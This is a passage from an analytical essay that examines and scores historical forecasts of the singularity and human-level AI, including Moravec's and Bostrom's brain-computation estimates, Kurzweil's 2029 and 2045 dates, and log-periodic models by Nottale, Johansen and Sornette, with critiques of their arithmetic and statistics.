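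Vinge's forecast is harder to score because he used "superhuman" in two senses. "Weak superhumanity" meant a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a brain, and "strong superhumanity" meant one that is better in kind. The strong sense fits his idea of the singularity better, since he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight however fast it ran. His routes through networks and interfaces have a looser standard, requiring only that observers could reasonably consider the users superhuman. Damien Sullivan argued on the email list that companies already qualify, because they build airliners that no single person fully understands. Someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had told Vinge that this version of the singularity happened centuries ago. If companies count, the singularity happened long before Vinge's window opened in 2005.

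## Extrapolating computer power: 2021, 2029 and 2045

Vinge took his estimates of when hardware would match the brain from a workshop. Other forecasters estimated the brain's computing power themselves, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find when a machine that powerful would be affordable. Some then added time for software. In 1988, for example, the computer scientist David Waltz expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. The research group AI Impacts includes his forecast in its *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015).

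### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because he had spent years programming robots to do some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) multiplied this by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain that plans or reasons is no harder to imitate than one that detects edges.

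His estimates and dates had changed several times by then, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later described.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s, for his 1988 book *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
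| 1990s, for his 1998 book *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date slipped by about 46 years, mostly because Moravec assumed a smaller budget. In 1974 he had calculated that the price of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, raising the brain estimate from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds only ten years, while cutting the budget from a few billion dollars to $1,000 adds more than thirty. He had first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but reduced the budget when nobody funded one. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computing, so his original budget was more realistic.

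Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought faster machines would let researchers evolve the algorithms, but he allowed some time for this. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have sufficient hardware in the 2020s, while in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. The 2050 date is in the middle range and concerns human-level machines.

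### Bostrom's range and Yudkowsky's series

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) set out the case that superintelligence, by which he meant much the same as Vinge's superhuman intelligence, would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower estimate of the brain's power. For his upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and about 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷.

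The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Computing power had to double about six times to reach the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ and sixteen times to reach the upper estimate of 10¹⁷. Assuming a doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom forecast that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. They reached both within those ranges. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

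Bostrom called his software forecast "a wild guess". He thought neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them in about fifteen years, by 2012. They did not, and AI advanced instead through backpropagation, a way of training neural networks by passing errors backwards through them. Bostrom had written that this method worked for a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Engineers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable connections. In a 2008 postscript, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance and said he had only meant to present the case for it.

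Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, added a feedback loop in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work. Once machines as capable as people do the designing, each doubling also makes the designers think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

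He dated this to 2021 by combining 1996 computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's power. If machines matched the brain in 2021, the series would end in 2025. Both years have passed without a singularity. Ord's objection to infinite growth applies here, since even an infinitely fast designer would have to wait for a factory to build the chip.

Yudkowsky later rejected the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the arrival of AGI depends on three factors, and that forecasters can extrapolate only one of them, the supply of computing power. One of the two unknowns is how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms. He argues that not knowing either one is enough to invalidate the date.

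### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil turned the price curve into a general theory, the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses each improvement to make the next one faster. In a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he argued that innovations multiply one another's effects. He also plotted a list of evolutionary milestones that get closer together towards the present, but he did not derive his forecast dates from this list.

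An appendix to the book in which Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, set out his main forecasts gives the law as a set of equations. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the resources people devote to computing. In slightly simplified notation,

V = aW

dW/dt = cNV

N = N₀e^(bt)

Knowledge makes computing cheaper, cheaper computing produces knowledge faster, and the resources grow exponentially. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives dW/dt = acN₀e^(bt)W, whose solution is

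W = W₀ exp[(acN₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1)]

This is the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred to a curve with a critical date. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but W stays finite because N grows on a fixed schedule. If N grew in proportion to W, then dW/dt would be proportional to W², and the curve would diverge as Solomonoff's did. As evidence of the shrinking doubling time, Kurzweil wrote that computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in mid-century, and every year by 2005.

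### Human-level AI in 2029

Kurzweil used three estimates of the brain's computing power, the first of which was Moravec's. The second came from the engineer Lloyd Watts, who needed 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. At least 0.1% of the brain's neurons do this work, which implies about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The third came from researchers at the University of Texas, who simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with 10⁸ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil took the agreement between the estimates as support and used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. But all three scale up from regions that handle perception or movement, so they could all be wrong about the computing power needed for reasoning.

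On Kurzweil's price curve, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. Specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet could bring this forward to about 2020. He allowed roughly another decade for software, which he expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he considered the mid-2020s a conservative estimate for effective models of the whole brain. In Big Think's interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he said the work would be complete by 2029.

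Kurzweil's criterion for success is the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a computer by text and try to tell which is which. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass it by 2029. Their rules, written in 2002, require three judges to question a computer and three people for two hours each. Language models have fooled judges in chats of a few minutes, but that does not settle the bet. The 2029 date is in the short range and is a forecast of AGI, not of the singularity.

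### How the arithmetic gives 2045

Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a profound transformation of human capability, as people merge with machines and technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced minds to follow. He dates it by comparing the computing capacity people build in a year with the capacity of all human brains. The table follows his book and the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015).

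| Step | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity built in a year (spending ÷ 1,000 × first row) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains (10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines built in a year ÷ human brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

Specialised chips and the use of idle machines could raise the capacity for the early 2030s to 10²⁹. Kurzweil did not place the singularity in that decade because he thought intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly. He chose 2045 because he expected an expansion to a billion times all human intelligence by then, which he considered profound enough.

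The date is therefore a threshold he chose, not a point where computing power becomes infinite. He writes that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels" of computation or anything else, and he extends the price curve well past that date. He projects that by 2080, $1,000 of computing could reproduce all human thought of the previous ten thousand years in ten microseconds.

AI Impacts finds it unclear why computers would transform society when they have a billion times the power of all human brains, but not when they merely equal them. The billion might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should have happened before computers reach that level. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's output of machines with the total stock of brains, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. More seriously, he never estimates how many years the necessary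 progress in software will take, so his argument doesn't show that the software will be ready in time.

Another weakness is the growth rate the forecast requires in its final years. A rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, so computing per dollar would have to double every five months to get there in about thirteen years. Yet in the questions and answers he published with the book, Kurzweil gives the pace as about one doubling a year, or a factor of a billion in thirty years. At that rate, computing would reach the threshold in the early 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter, which is the least certain part of the law.

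Because of the same assumption, he worried little about errors in his estimate of the brain's computation. He calculated that the singularity would come about eight years later if the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he thought, fifteen years later if it needs a million times more, and twenty-one years later if it needs a billion times more. If computing power instead doubled steadily every two years, those delays would be about twenty, forty and sixty years.

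### What happened to the hardware curve

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain still vary widely. Moravec's first estimate was 10¹² operations per second. Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹, and Bostrom calculated in 2005 that simulating a whole brain in the detail planned by the Swiss Blue Brain project would take 2 × 10¹⁹. The highest figure is twenty million times the lowest, or about 24 doublings. The estimates vary partly because the goals differ, since a machine could think as well as a person without copying every neuron.

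*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking the twentieth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, compares Kurzweil's curve with the price data he later published himself. In 2023, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but it bought about a hundredth of that. Even this comparison favours Kurzweil, because the most recent machine in his data is a Google chip designed for AI, and he had expected specialised chips to be a thousand times ahead of general-purpose ones. Prices would have had to fall another hundredfold in three years to return to the curve by 2026, and they did not.

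Computing did get cheaper very quickly. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil put personal computers at just over 10⁹ calculations per second, so 10¹⁴ in 2023 is a gain of nearly a hundred thousand times, or a doubling about every thirteen months. Part of that gain came from switching to chips that do simpler arithmetic. The expected acceleration did not appear, though it had seemed real for a while. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López found that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Projecting this forward gives about 10³⁵ by the mid-2040s, the same as Kurzweil's figure, but this assumes that a 21-year trend will continue for nearly forty more years.

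*Halfway to the Singularity* describes 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 as much more likely by 2045, and 10¹⁹ as the most anyone could hope for. At 10¹⁶, a trillion dollars a year would buy a tenth of humanity's brainpower by Kurzweil's measure. At 10¹⁹, it would buy a hundred times humanity's brainpower, but that is still only a ten-millionth of his threshold, and no plausible increase in spending could close the gap.

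Kurzweil nevertheless kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), though he now predicts a smaller change. The publisher's description says he expects people to enhance their intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and he gave a newspaper the same figure that June. His earlier figure was a billionfold. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but a thousandfold reduction with no change of date suggests that the arithmetic no longer determines the year. The new book also puts more emphasis on how people would merge with computers, through brain implants with millions of channels that connect the cortex to them. It still stresses exponential price trends but, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, avoids numerical forecasts of them.

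Computer prices have not followed the curve Kurzweil predicted, but this is less of a problem for his 2029 forecast. He tied human-level AI to a $1,000 machine, but the first human-level system would still fulfill the forecast if it cost billions.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the software assumption in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that human-level software would require a scientific understanding of human thought. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress towards that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance. They also regarded the law of accelerating returns as a description of past trends that might not continue. They expected people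 at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied that the brain is less complicated than it looks. Its design has to fit in the genome, which he had estimated in 2005 to contain only thirty to a hundred million bytes once repetition is removed. The genome can't specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a modest number of patterns, as the cerebellum repeats its basic wiring billions of times. He also defended the law by comparing technology to a gas, which behaves regularly as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He thought overall progress was regular in the same way, even though individual projects were unpredictable.

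The genome argument puts an upper limit on the length of the brain's initial description, but not on the time scientists will need to work out what that description does. They have had a nearly complete human genome since 2003 but still lack the effective model of the whole brain that Kurzweil expected by the mid-2020s, so Allen and Greaves have been more accurate about neuroscience so far.

Both sides thought that understanding the brain was the main route to human-level software. Developers instead trained large neural networks on text, images and other data, and got systems that can converse, write programs and prove theorems without anyone first explaining how people do these things. This weakens the complexity brake as an argument against AGI, but it also means Kurzweil's 2029 forecast could come true for reasons other than his own. Economists separately object that even very capable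 machines might not speed up the whole economy.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's reputation rests partly on his earlier predictions, but assessors differ greatly on how accurate they were. In 2012, volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked 172 claims from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that were due by 2009. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, they judged 42% true, 46% false and 12% too vague to assess. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* reports that Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy for 147 predictions. He divided the material into fewer items and counted predictions as essentially correct if they came true a year or two late.

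One of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 shows how much his accuracy rating depends on how the forecasts are marked. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by then computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and everyone would have constant, very fast wireless internet. The wireless prediction was roughly right within a few years, but the other two were not.

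In 2020, LessWrong volunteers checked Kurzweil's claims that were due by 2019. They judged 24% of 105 claims true and 67% false. Many of the predictions that had failed in the first check had come true by the second, so he had often been right about the direction but too early with the date. Timing errors matter most for a forecast that consists only of a date. His accuracy also fell by almost half when the horizon grew from ten years to twenty, and his 2005 forecast put the singularity forty years away.

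### A later curve from translation

In 2022 the Italian company Translated based a forecast on people's working time instead of computer prices. It measured how long professional translators spent correcting each word of a machine translation. The average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds. Correcting another professional's translation takes about 1 second per word, and the company extended the trend to reach that level around the end of the decade. News reports presented the projected date as the date of the singularity.

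Translated's measure has an advantage over Kurzweil's because it tracks what a machine can do, not just how fast it runs. But the trend leads only to parity with people at one task. A program can translate superbly without being able to run an experiment or manage a company, so matching professional translators wouldn't prove that it was close to general intelligence. Translated argues that it would, because language is among the hardest problems for machines. The trend also couldn't continue far beyond parity, because a translator needs time to read each word even when there is nothing to correct.

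## Fractal and log-periodic models: 2052 and 2080

Kurzweil himself chose the threshold that determines his date. From the late 1990s, three French researchers and two physicists in California instead looked for a critical date in the timing of past events. If the intervals between crises keep shrinking by the same factor, the crises converge on a date that can be calculated. The French group put this date at 2080, give or take thirty years, which is in the long range, though its margin of error begins in 2050. The Californian pair put it at 2052, give or take ten years, which is in the middle range.

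### Intervals that shrink by a constant factor

A fractal is a shape that repeats its structure at smaller and smaller scales. You can make a simple one by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The left or right third of the result matches the whole if you magnify it by a factor of 3, but not by a factor of 2. Physicists call this discrete scale invariance, because the pattern repeats only at certain magnifications (here 3, 9, 27 and so on).

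Log-periodic forecasts apply the idea to the time left before a critical date, T_c. Nottale (2008), in *Scale relativity and fractal space-time*, takes a series of events T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and assumes that each interval is longer than the next by a constant factor g, the scale ratio:

(T_n − T_(n−1)) / (T_(n+1) − T_n) = g

If the first interval lasts D years, the later ones last D/g, D/g² and so on. When g is greater than one, they add up to a finite total, Dg/(g − 1), so the series ends at T_c = T₀ + Dg/(g − 1). After n events, the remaining intervals form the same series at 1/gⁿ of its original size. The time left is therefore (T_c − T₀)/gⁿ, which gives

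T_n = T_c − (T_c − T₀)/gⁿ

The series is called log-periodic because the logarithm of the time left falls by the same amount, log g, at every event. If g is less than one, the intervals get longer and the events spread out from a critical date in the past.

For economic crises, the French group found a T_c of 2080 and a g of 1.32. With these values, a crisis in 2000 would come 80 years before T_c. Dividing 80 by 1.32 leaves 60.6 years, so the next crisis would come in about 2019. Dividing twice more leaves 45.9 and then 34.8 years, which puts the following crises in about 2034 and 2045. From about 2076, the crises would be less than a year apart.

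Nottale points out that three events are enough to fix both g and T_c, which he sees as an advantage because every later date is then a prediction. But any three dates will fit the formula perfectly if the second gap is shorter than the first, so only the fourth and later dates can be evidence for a log-periodic law.

### From fossils to economic crises

Laurent Nottale, an astrophysicist at the Paris Observatory, has tried to extend Einstein's principle of relativity to changes of scale. In a 1999 paper with the palaeontologist Jean Chaline and the economist Pierre Grou, he asked whether the tree of life is a fractal. They treated the time between major evolutionary steps as the length of a branch and fitted the formula to several lineages. Vidal (2009), in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, published Chaline's long account of the results.

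| Lineage | Dates used | Critical date (million years) | Scale ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, from its origin to live birth | 7 | 32 ± 60 ago | 1.83 |
| Primates | 14 | 2.1 ± 1.0 ahead | 1.76 |
| North American horses | 16 | 1.0 ± 2.0 ago | 1.32 |
| Rodents | 15 | 7 ± 3 ahead | 1.32 |
| Sauropod dinosaurs | 10 | 128 ± 10 ago | 1.41 |
| Theropod dinosaurs | 10 | 139 ± 4 ago | 2.02 |
| Echinoderms (slowing down) | 5 | 575 ± 25 ago | 1.67 |

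A third group of dinosaurs, the ornithischians, showed no significant pattern. The successful fits are also less independent than they appear in the table, because Chaline usually added dates for a lineage's ancestors, going back to the origin of life. Sauropods and theropods each have only five dates of their own, so half the dates in each fit come from their ancestors.

Chaline suggests that an accelerating lineage exhausts its capacity to evolve at the critical date. This need not be a dramatic moment, since the dinosaurs survived for more than sixty million years after their own critical date.

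The human series comes from Grou, who described economic history since the Neolithic as a succession of dominant centres, with crises that came faster and faster. Johansen and Sornette list the median dates of fourteen crises: 6500, 3000, 900 and 100 BC, then AD 400, 800, 1100, 1400, 1650, 1775, 1830, 1880, 1935 and 1975. A fit to these dates gave g = 1.32 ± 0.018 and T_c = 2080 ± 30.

The scale ratio is hard to recover from the list. Between the first crisis and the last, the time left before 2080 falls from 8,580 years to 105, an average ratio of 1.40 over thirteen steps. An average of 1.32 would require sixteen steps, so the group probably assumed that some of the longer gaps hide a missing crisis. This may be reasonable, but the error of ±0.018 doesn't account for the freedom to insert missing events.

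In 1996, the formula put the next crisis between 1997 and 2000, and Nottale counts the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 in its favour. The next two windows were 2015–2020 and 2030–2035. Nottale published these in December 2008, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, which falls outside all three windows. The pandemic recession of 2020 falls in the last year of the second window. Nottale treats the dates as peaks of probability, so one crisis between peaks doesn't refute him. But the first two windows cover ten of the twenty-four years from 1997 to 2020, so one or two successes would be unremarkable even if the formula had no predictive value.

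### How strong is the evidence?

To estimate a critical date, T_c, the group plotted the logarithm of the time left before T_c against the rank of each event, and tried different values of T_c until the points lay as close as possible to a straight line. They measured the fit with Student's t, a statistic that rises as the scatter falls. For the economic crises, t reached 145, and they put the probability of a value this high arising by chance at less than one in ten thousand.

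A high t is weaker evidence here than elsewhere. Dates in chronological order always rise with their rank, so even random dates lie somewhere near a line. The group's probabilities seem to allow for this. With seven dates, as in the tree of life, a t of 36 would ordinarily mean a probability of less than one in a million, but the group gives three in a thousand. The probabilities cannot allow for how someone chose the dates. Grou's book first appeared in 1987, before anyone fitted the formula to its crises, so he is unlikely to have picked them to suit it, though he already believed that the crises were accelerating.

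The palaeontologist Eric Buffetaut criticised the 1999 paper in a commentary, and its three authors replied later that year, according to the bibliography in *Fractal structure of evolutionary trees* (2002). In his chapter in Vidal's volume, Chaline defends the method against three objections.

One objection is that geologists date old events less precisely than recent ones, which could produce a log-periodic pattern by itself. Chaline replies that imprecise dating can't explain lineages that slow down. Another objection, which Sornette raised with the authors privately, is that more events are missing from the older record. Chaline thinks the number of missing events would have to be unreasonably large, because the intervals shrink from about a billion years to a few million. He also cites work that found the fossil record fairly complete.

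The third objection concerns the choice of events. His answer to it is the most useful because it offers a test. Adding minor events should reduce g (doubling their number replaces g with its square root) but leave T_c unchanged. When colleagues proposed a longer list of thirteen primate dates, g fell from 1.76 to 1.23, while T_c moved from 2.1 ± 1.0 to 5.8 ± 4.0 million years from now. The two critical dates agree within their errors, but the errors are large. For rodents, Chaline gives 7, 12 or 27 million years from now, depending on how he interprets the early part of the record.

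These answers work better for fossils than for economic crises. Written records become much more complete towards the present, and eight of Grou's fourteen crises fall in the last thousand years, compared with two before 1000 BC. A historian with equally good records of ancient Egypt might have found more crises there, which would make the acceleration look weaker.

Nottale also used a curve with a critical date, without the steps, to forecast the area of Arctic sea ice each September. The curve anticipated the low figures of 2007 and 2008, which models with a steady rate of loss had missed. It then predicted that the ice would disappear completely by September 2011. With new data, Nottale moved the date to 2014 or 2015. The smallest area on record, in September 2012, was about 3.4 million square kilometres. So a critical curve can fit past data better than a straight line and predict the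 next two points, but still give a badly wrong critical date.

### Adding a wave to the growth curve

Johansen and Sornette worked with continuous measurements instead of lists of events. They used United Nations estimates of world population since the year 0, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, and six stock indices, the longest of which was a version of the Dow Jones that runs back to 1790. They began with a power law:

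p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^z

When z is negative, p becomes infinite at t_c. The best fit to population gave a critical date of 2078, about half a century later than von Foerster's. Fits to two American stock indices, the Dow and the S&P, gave 2068 and 2067. The authors didn't trust any of these dates, because many different values of t_c fitted the noisy data almost equally well.

They suspected that some of the noise was a real oscillation. In a power law, multiplying the time left by any factor simply multiplies the answer by a constant. Discrete scale invariance requires this for only one factor, λ, and its powers. That leaves room for a wave that repeats each time the time left shrinks by λ. Mathematically, the exponent z becomes a complex number, β + iω, and the real part of (t_c − t)^(β+iω) contains a cosine. The full formula is

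p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos[ω ln(t_c − t) + φ]

Here ω sets how quickly the waves follow one another, C sets their height and φ sets their starting point. The cosine completes a cycle whenever ω ln(t_c − t) changes by 2π. The time left has then shrunk by

λ = exp(2π/ω)

For population, ω was about 6, so each peak is e^(2π/6), or about 2.8, times closer to the critical date than the one before. Adding the wave cut the typical error of the fit by a factor of nearly four and moved the critical date to 2056. The same formula had a second solution, with a critical date of 2079.

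The improvement is large, but the formula has seven adjustable numbers and the population record had eighteen points. Johansen and Sornette argue that A, B and C shouldn't count as free parameters, because they can be calculated with ordinary algebra once the others are known. But they are calculated to fit the data as closely as possible, so they still make the fit look better.

They also tested whether the wave was real by subtracting the fitted trend and searching the remainder for a regular rhythm, and they found one close to the expected frequency. The test is only partly independent, because the trend and critical date they used to prepare the data came from a fit that already contained the wave.

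### Eight versions of the population record

Johansen and Sornette fitted eight versions of the population data to see how stable the date was. Three versions left out early points and gave 2053, 2059 and 2058. The other five began in the year 0 but ended in different years.

| Last year of data | Critical date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
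| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

The estimate of 2052 ± 10 summarises seven of the eight versions. It excludes the version ending in 1970 because that version's date and scale ratio disagreed with the rest.

The order of the dates matters more than their spread. As the record gets longer, the critical date moves later, and it is always between 53 and 64 years away. Von Foerster's date was 66 years away when he published it. An event with a fixed date would get closer as the data accumulated, but Johansen and Sornette's critical date stays roughly sixty years away instead of settling on 2052.

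The cause is probably the slowdown in population growth after 1970. A curve with a critical date can fit slower growth only if that date is later, so each new decade of data moves the date later again. Extended to 2026, the best fit with the wave gives roughly 14 billion people, compared with an actual population of 8.3 billion.

Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that nobody counted the populations of past centuries and that the published figures all come from some kind of statistical model. A smooth model can introduce a smooth wave into the estimates. World output isn't a fully independent check, because DeLong relied heavily on population to estimate ancient output.

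### The Dow as a test

Johansen and Sornette had about 2,500 monthly values for the Dow, enough to fit a more elaborate formula in which the frequency of the wave changes over time. They fitted it to the logarithm of the index. The best fit gave 2053, with an ω of 6.5, and they found the agreement with the population results (2056 and 6.3) remarkable.

Part of it comes from how they chose among the fits. They discarded most of the solutions and kept five, accepting only those with β and ω in the ranges they had seen in the run-up to earlier stock market crashes. This rule made an ω of about 6 likely in advance.

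| Critical date | Typical error of the fit |
|---|---|
| 2053 | 0.23582 |
| 2046 | 0.23584 |
| 2067 | 0.23644 |
| 2009 | 0.27459 |
| 2007 | 0.27461 |

The first two errors differ by about one part in ten thousand, but their dates are seven years apart. The first three differ by less than 0.3%, and their dates span twenty-one years. The data hardly distinguish between these dates, so the authors' preference for 2053 rests on a difference too small to mean anything and on their view of which parameter values look reasonable. The Dow peaked in October 2007 and had lost more than half its value by March 2009, so somebody who had picked the date from either of the two worst fits could have claimed a success.

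Johansen and Sornette also made checkable predictions for the Dow, which was at about 11,000 at the beginning of 2000. Their equation predicted 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They noted that these levels were close to those in three bullish books published in 1999, including one that forecast 100,000 as early as 2020.

The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, its highest close in those three years. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. Early in 2026 it was near 50,000 and would have had to double within the year to reach the second target.

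The first target was a weak test, because steady growth of about 7% a year would have been enough to meet it, and missing it by a year or so is not a serious failure. The second target did test the acceleration, because the equation required growth of about 16% a year between 2020 and 2026, but the acceleration did not happen. Johansen and Sornette had called the exponential model "utterly inadequate" for these indices, yet with hindsight, constant growth of 6% a year from 11,000 gives 50,000 after twenty-six years.

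They advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt" close to the critical date, but in 2026 that date was still twenty-seven years away. The formula does give an absurd result at the critical date. Because β is positive in this fit, the index stays finite while its growth rate becomes infinite, but the Dow would still reach about 80 billion.

### Why the dates might agree

The authors had an economic explanation for a shared critical date. Let A be the stock of technology and K the stock of capital, and suppose that each helps the other to grow:

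dA/dt = bA^θK^β

dK/dt = aA^(1−α)K^α

Here a and b are positive constants, α is between zero and one, and β now measures how much capital helps research. If capital is fixed, technology becomes infinite at a finite date only if θ is greater than one. If capital also grows, it is enough for θ + β to be greater than one. For example, if θ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, neither technology nor capital would become infinite at a finite date if the other were fixed, but when both grow, they become infinite on the same date. Adding population to the loop has a similar effect.

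This shows that a common date is possible and makes a hyperbolic economy less arbitrary, but it does not show that θ and β are large enough in the real world. The authors also drew support from a simpler model by Michael Kremer, which predicts an exponent z of −1 for population and output. Their stock indices gave values near −1, but they had taken the logarithm of each index first, so the indices themselves would be growing much faster than Kremer's hyperbola. For population, which they did not log, the power law gave −1.9.

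### The rounded-off singularity

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing for thirty years and expected readers to reject their theory for that reason. They answered that singularities in nature are always rounded off before anything becomes infinite. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles, and without friction the wobble would become infinitely fast. In practice, air resistance and contact with the table stop the coin first, even though it was approaching a singularity. Likewise, they argued, the eighty years between the peak of population growth and the critical date are only 4% of a two-thousand-year record, so the slowdown would mean that humanity had already entered the transition.

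This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a literal infinity, but it creates a problem for the date. If population began to leave the curve in 1970, later figures reflect the rounding rather than the curve and should not help to locate the critical date. The only version of the data that excludes them ends in 1970 and gives 2034, but the authors set that version aside. The defence also makes the theory hard to test, since faster growth would confirm the approach to the singularity and slower growth would confirm that the transition had begun.

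### After the critical date

These forecasts predict that the present pattern of growth must end, but none of them involves machine intelligence. Their formulas contain dates, populations and prices, and Nottale says his analysis takes no account of the nature of the events.

Johansen and Sornette describe several things that might follow the change. Humanity might fall into a severe recession as it exhausts the planet, with wealthy communities living behind fortifications. It might move to an economy that values knowledge above material goods, because one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anybody else from using it. Or it might colonise other planets and begin a new period of acceleration, with another singularity centuries later. They do not think new technology of the familiar kind could prevent the change, because innovation helps drive growth towards the critical date.

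Later researchers used the same method but forecast less dramatic outcomes. In 2012, Askar Akaev, Viktor Sadovnichy and Andrey Korotayev published a population model with a critical point in the early 2050s, when world population peaks and then declines towards a stable level. They also applied critical curves to the prices of oil and gold. Their date is almost the same as Johansen and Sornette's, but the event they forecast is the end of a demographic transition.

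Brissaud, Chaline and colleagues (2012), in *Expansions territoriales log-périodiques*, applied the formula to the past growth of the Russian and Roman empires. They found three waves of Russian conquest, centred on 1472, 1607 and 1858, and calculated that the series began in about 1290, with each gap 1.71 times as long as the one before. They connect this starting date with Prince Daniel of Moscow, who began expanding his territory in the late thirteenth century. Fitting the formula exactly to their three dates gives a ratio of 1.86 and a start in about 1315, more than ten years after Daniel's death.

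## Lists of evolutionary milestones: 2027 to 2040

Other forecasters have looked for shrinking intervals in the whole history of life. They list major transitions, from the first cells to the computer, measure the gaps between them, and calculate when the gaps would shrink to zero. Unlike the French group's list of economic crises, these lists mix very different kinds of event, and the longest runs from the first stars to the Internet. The resulting dates include 2027 and 2029, in the short range, and 2040, in the middle range. One calculation gave 2004.

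### From a list to a rate

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant in Switzerland, wanted to measure how complexity has grown. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources. He merged events that clustered together and ended up with 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, then

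ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is the shared importance and ΔT is the gap. Milestones that crowd together must therefore add more and more complexity. Modis never measures complexity directly, so the dates are the only data.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang from this list and plotted the other 27 milestones, with the time to the next event on one axis and the time before the present on the other. He called the acceleration exponential.

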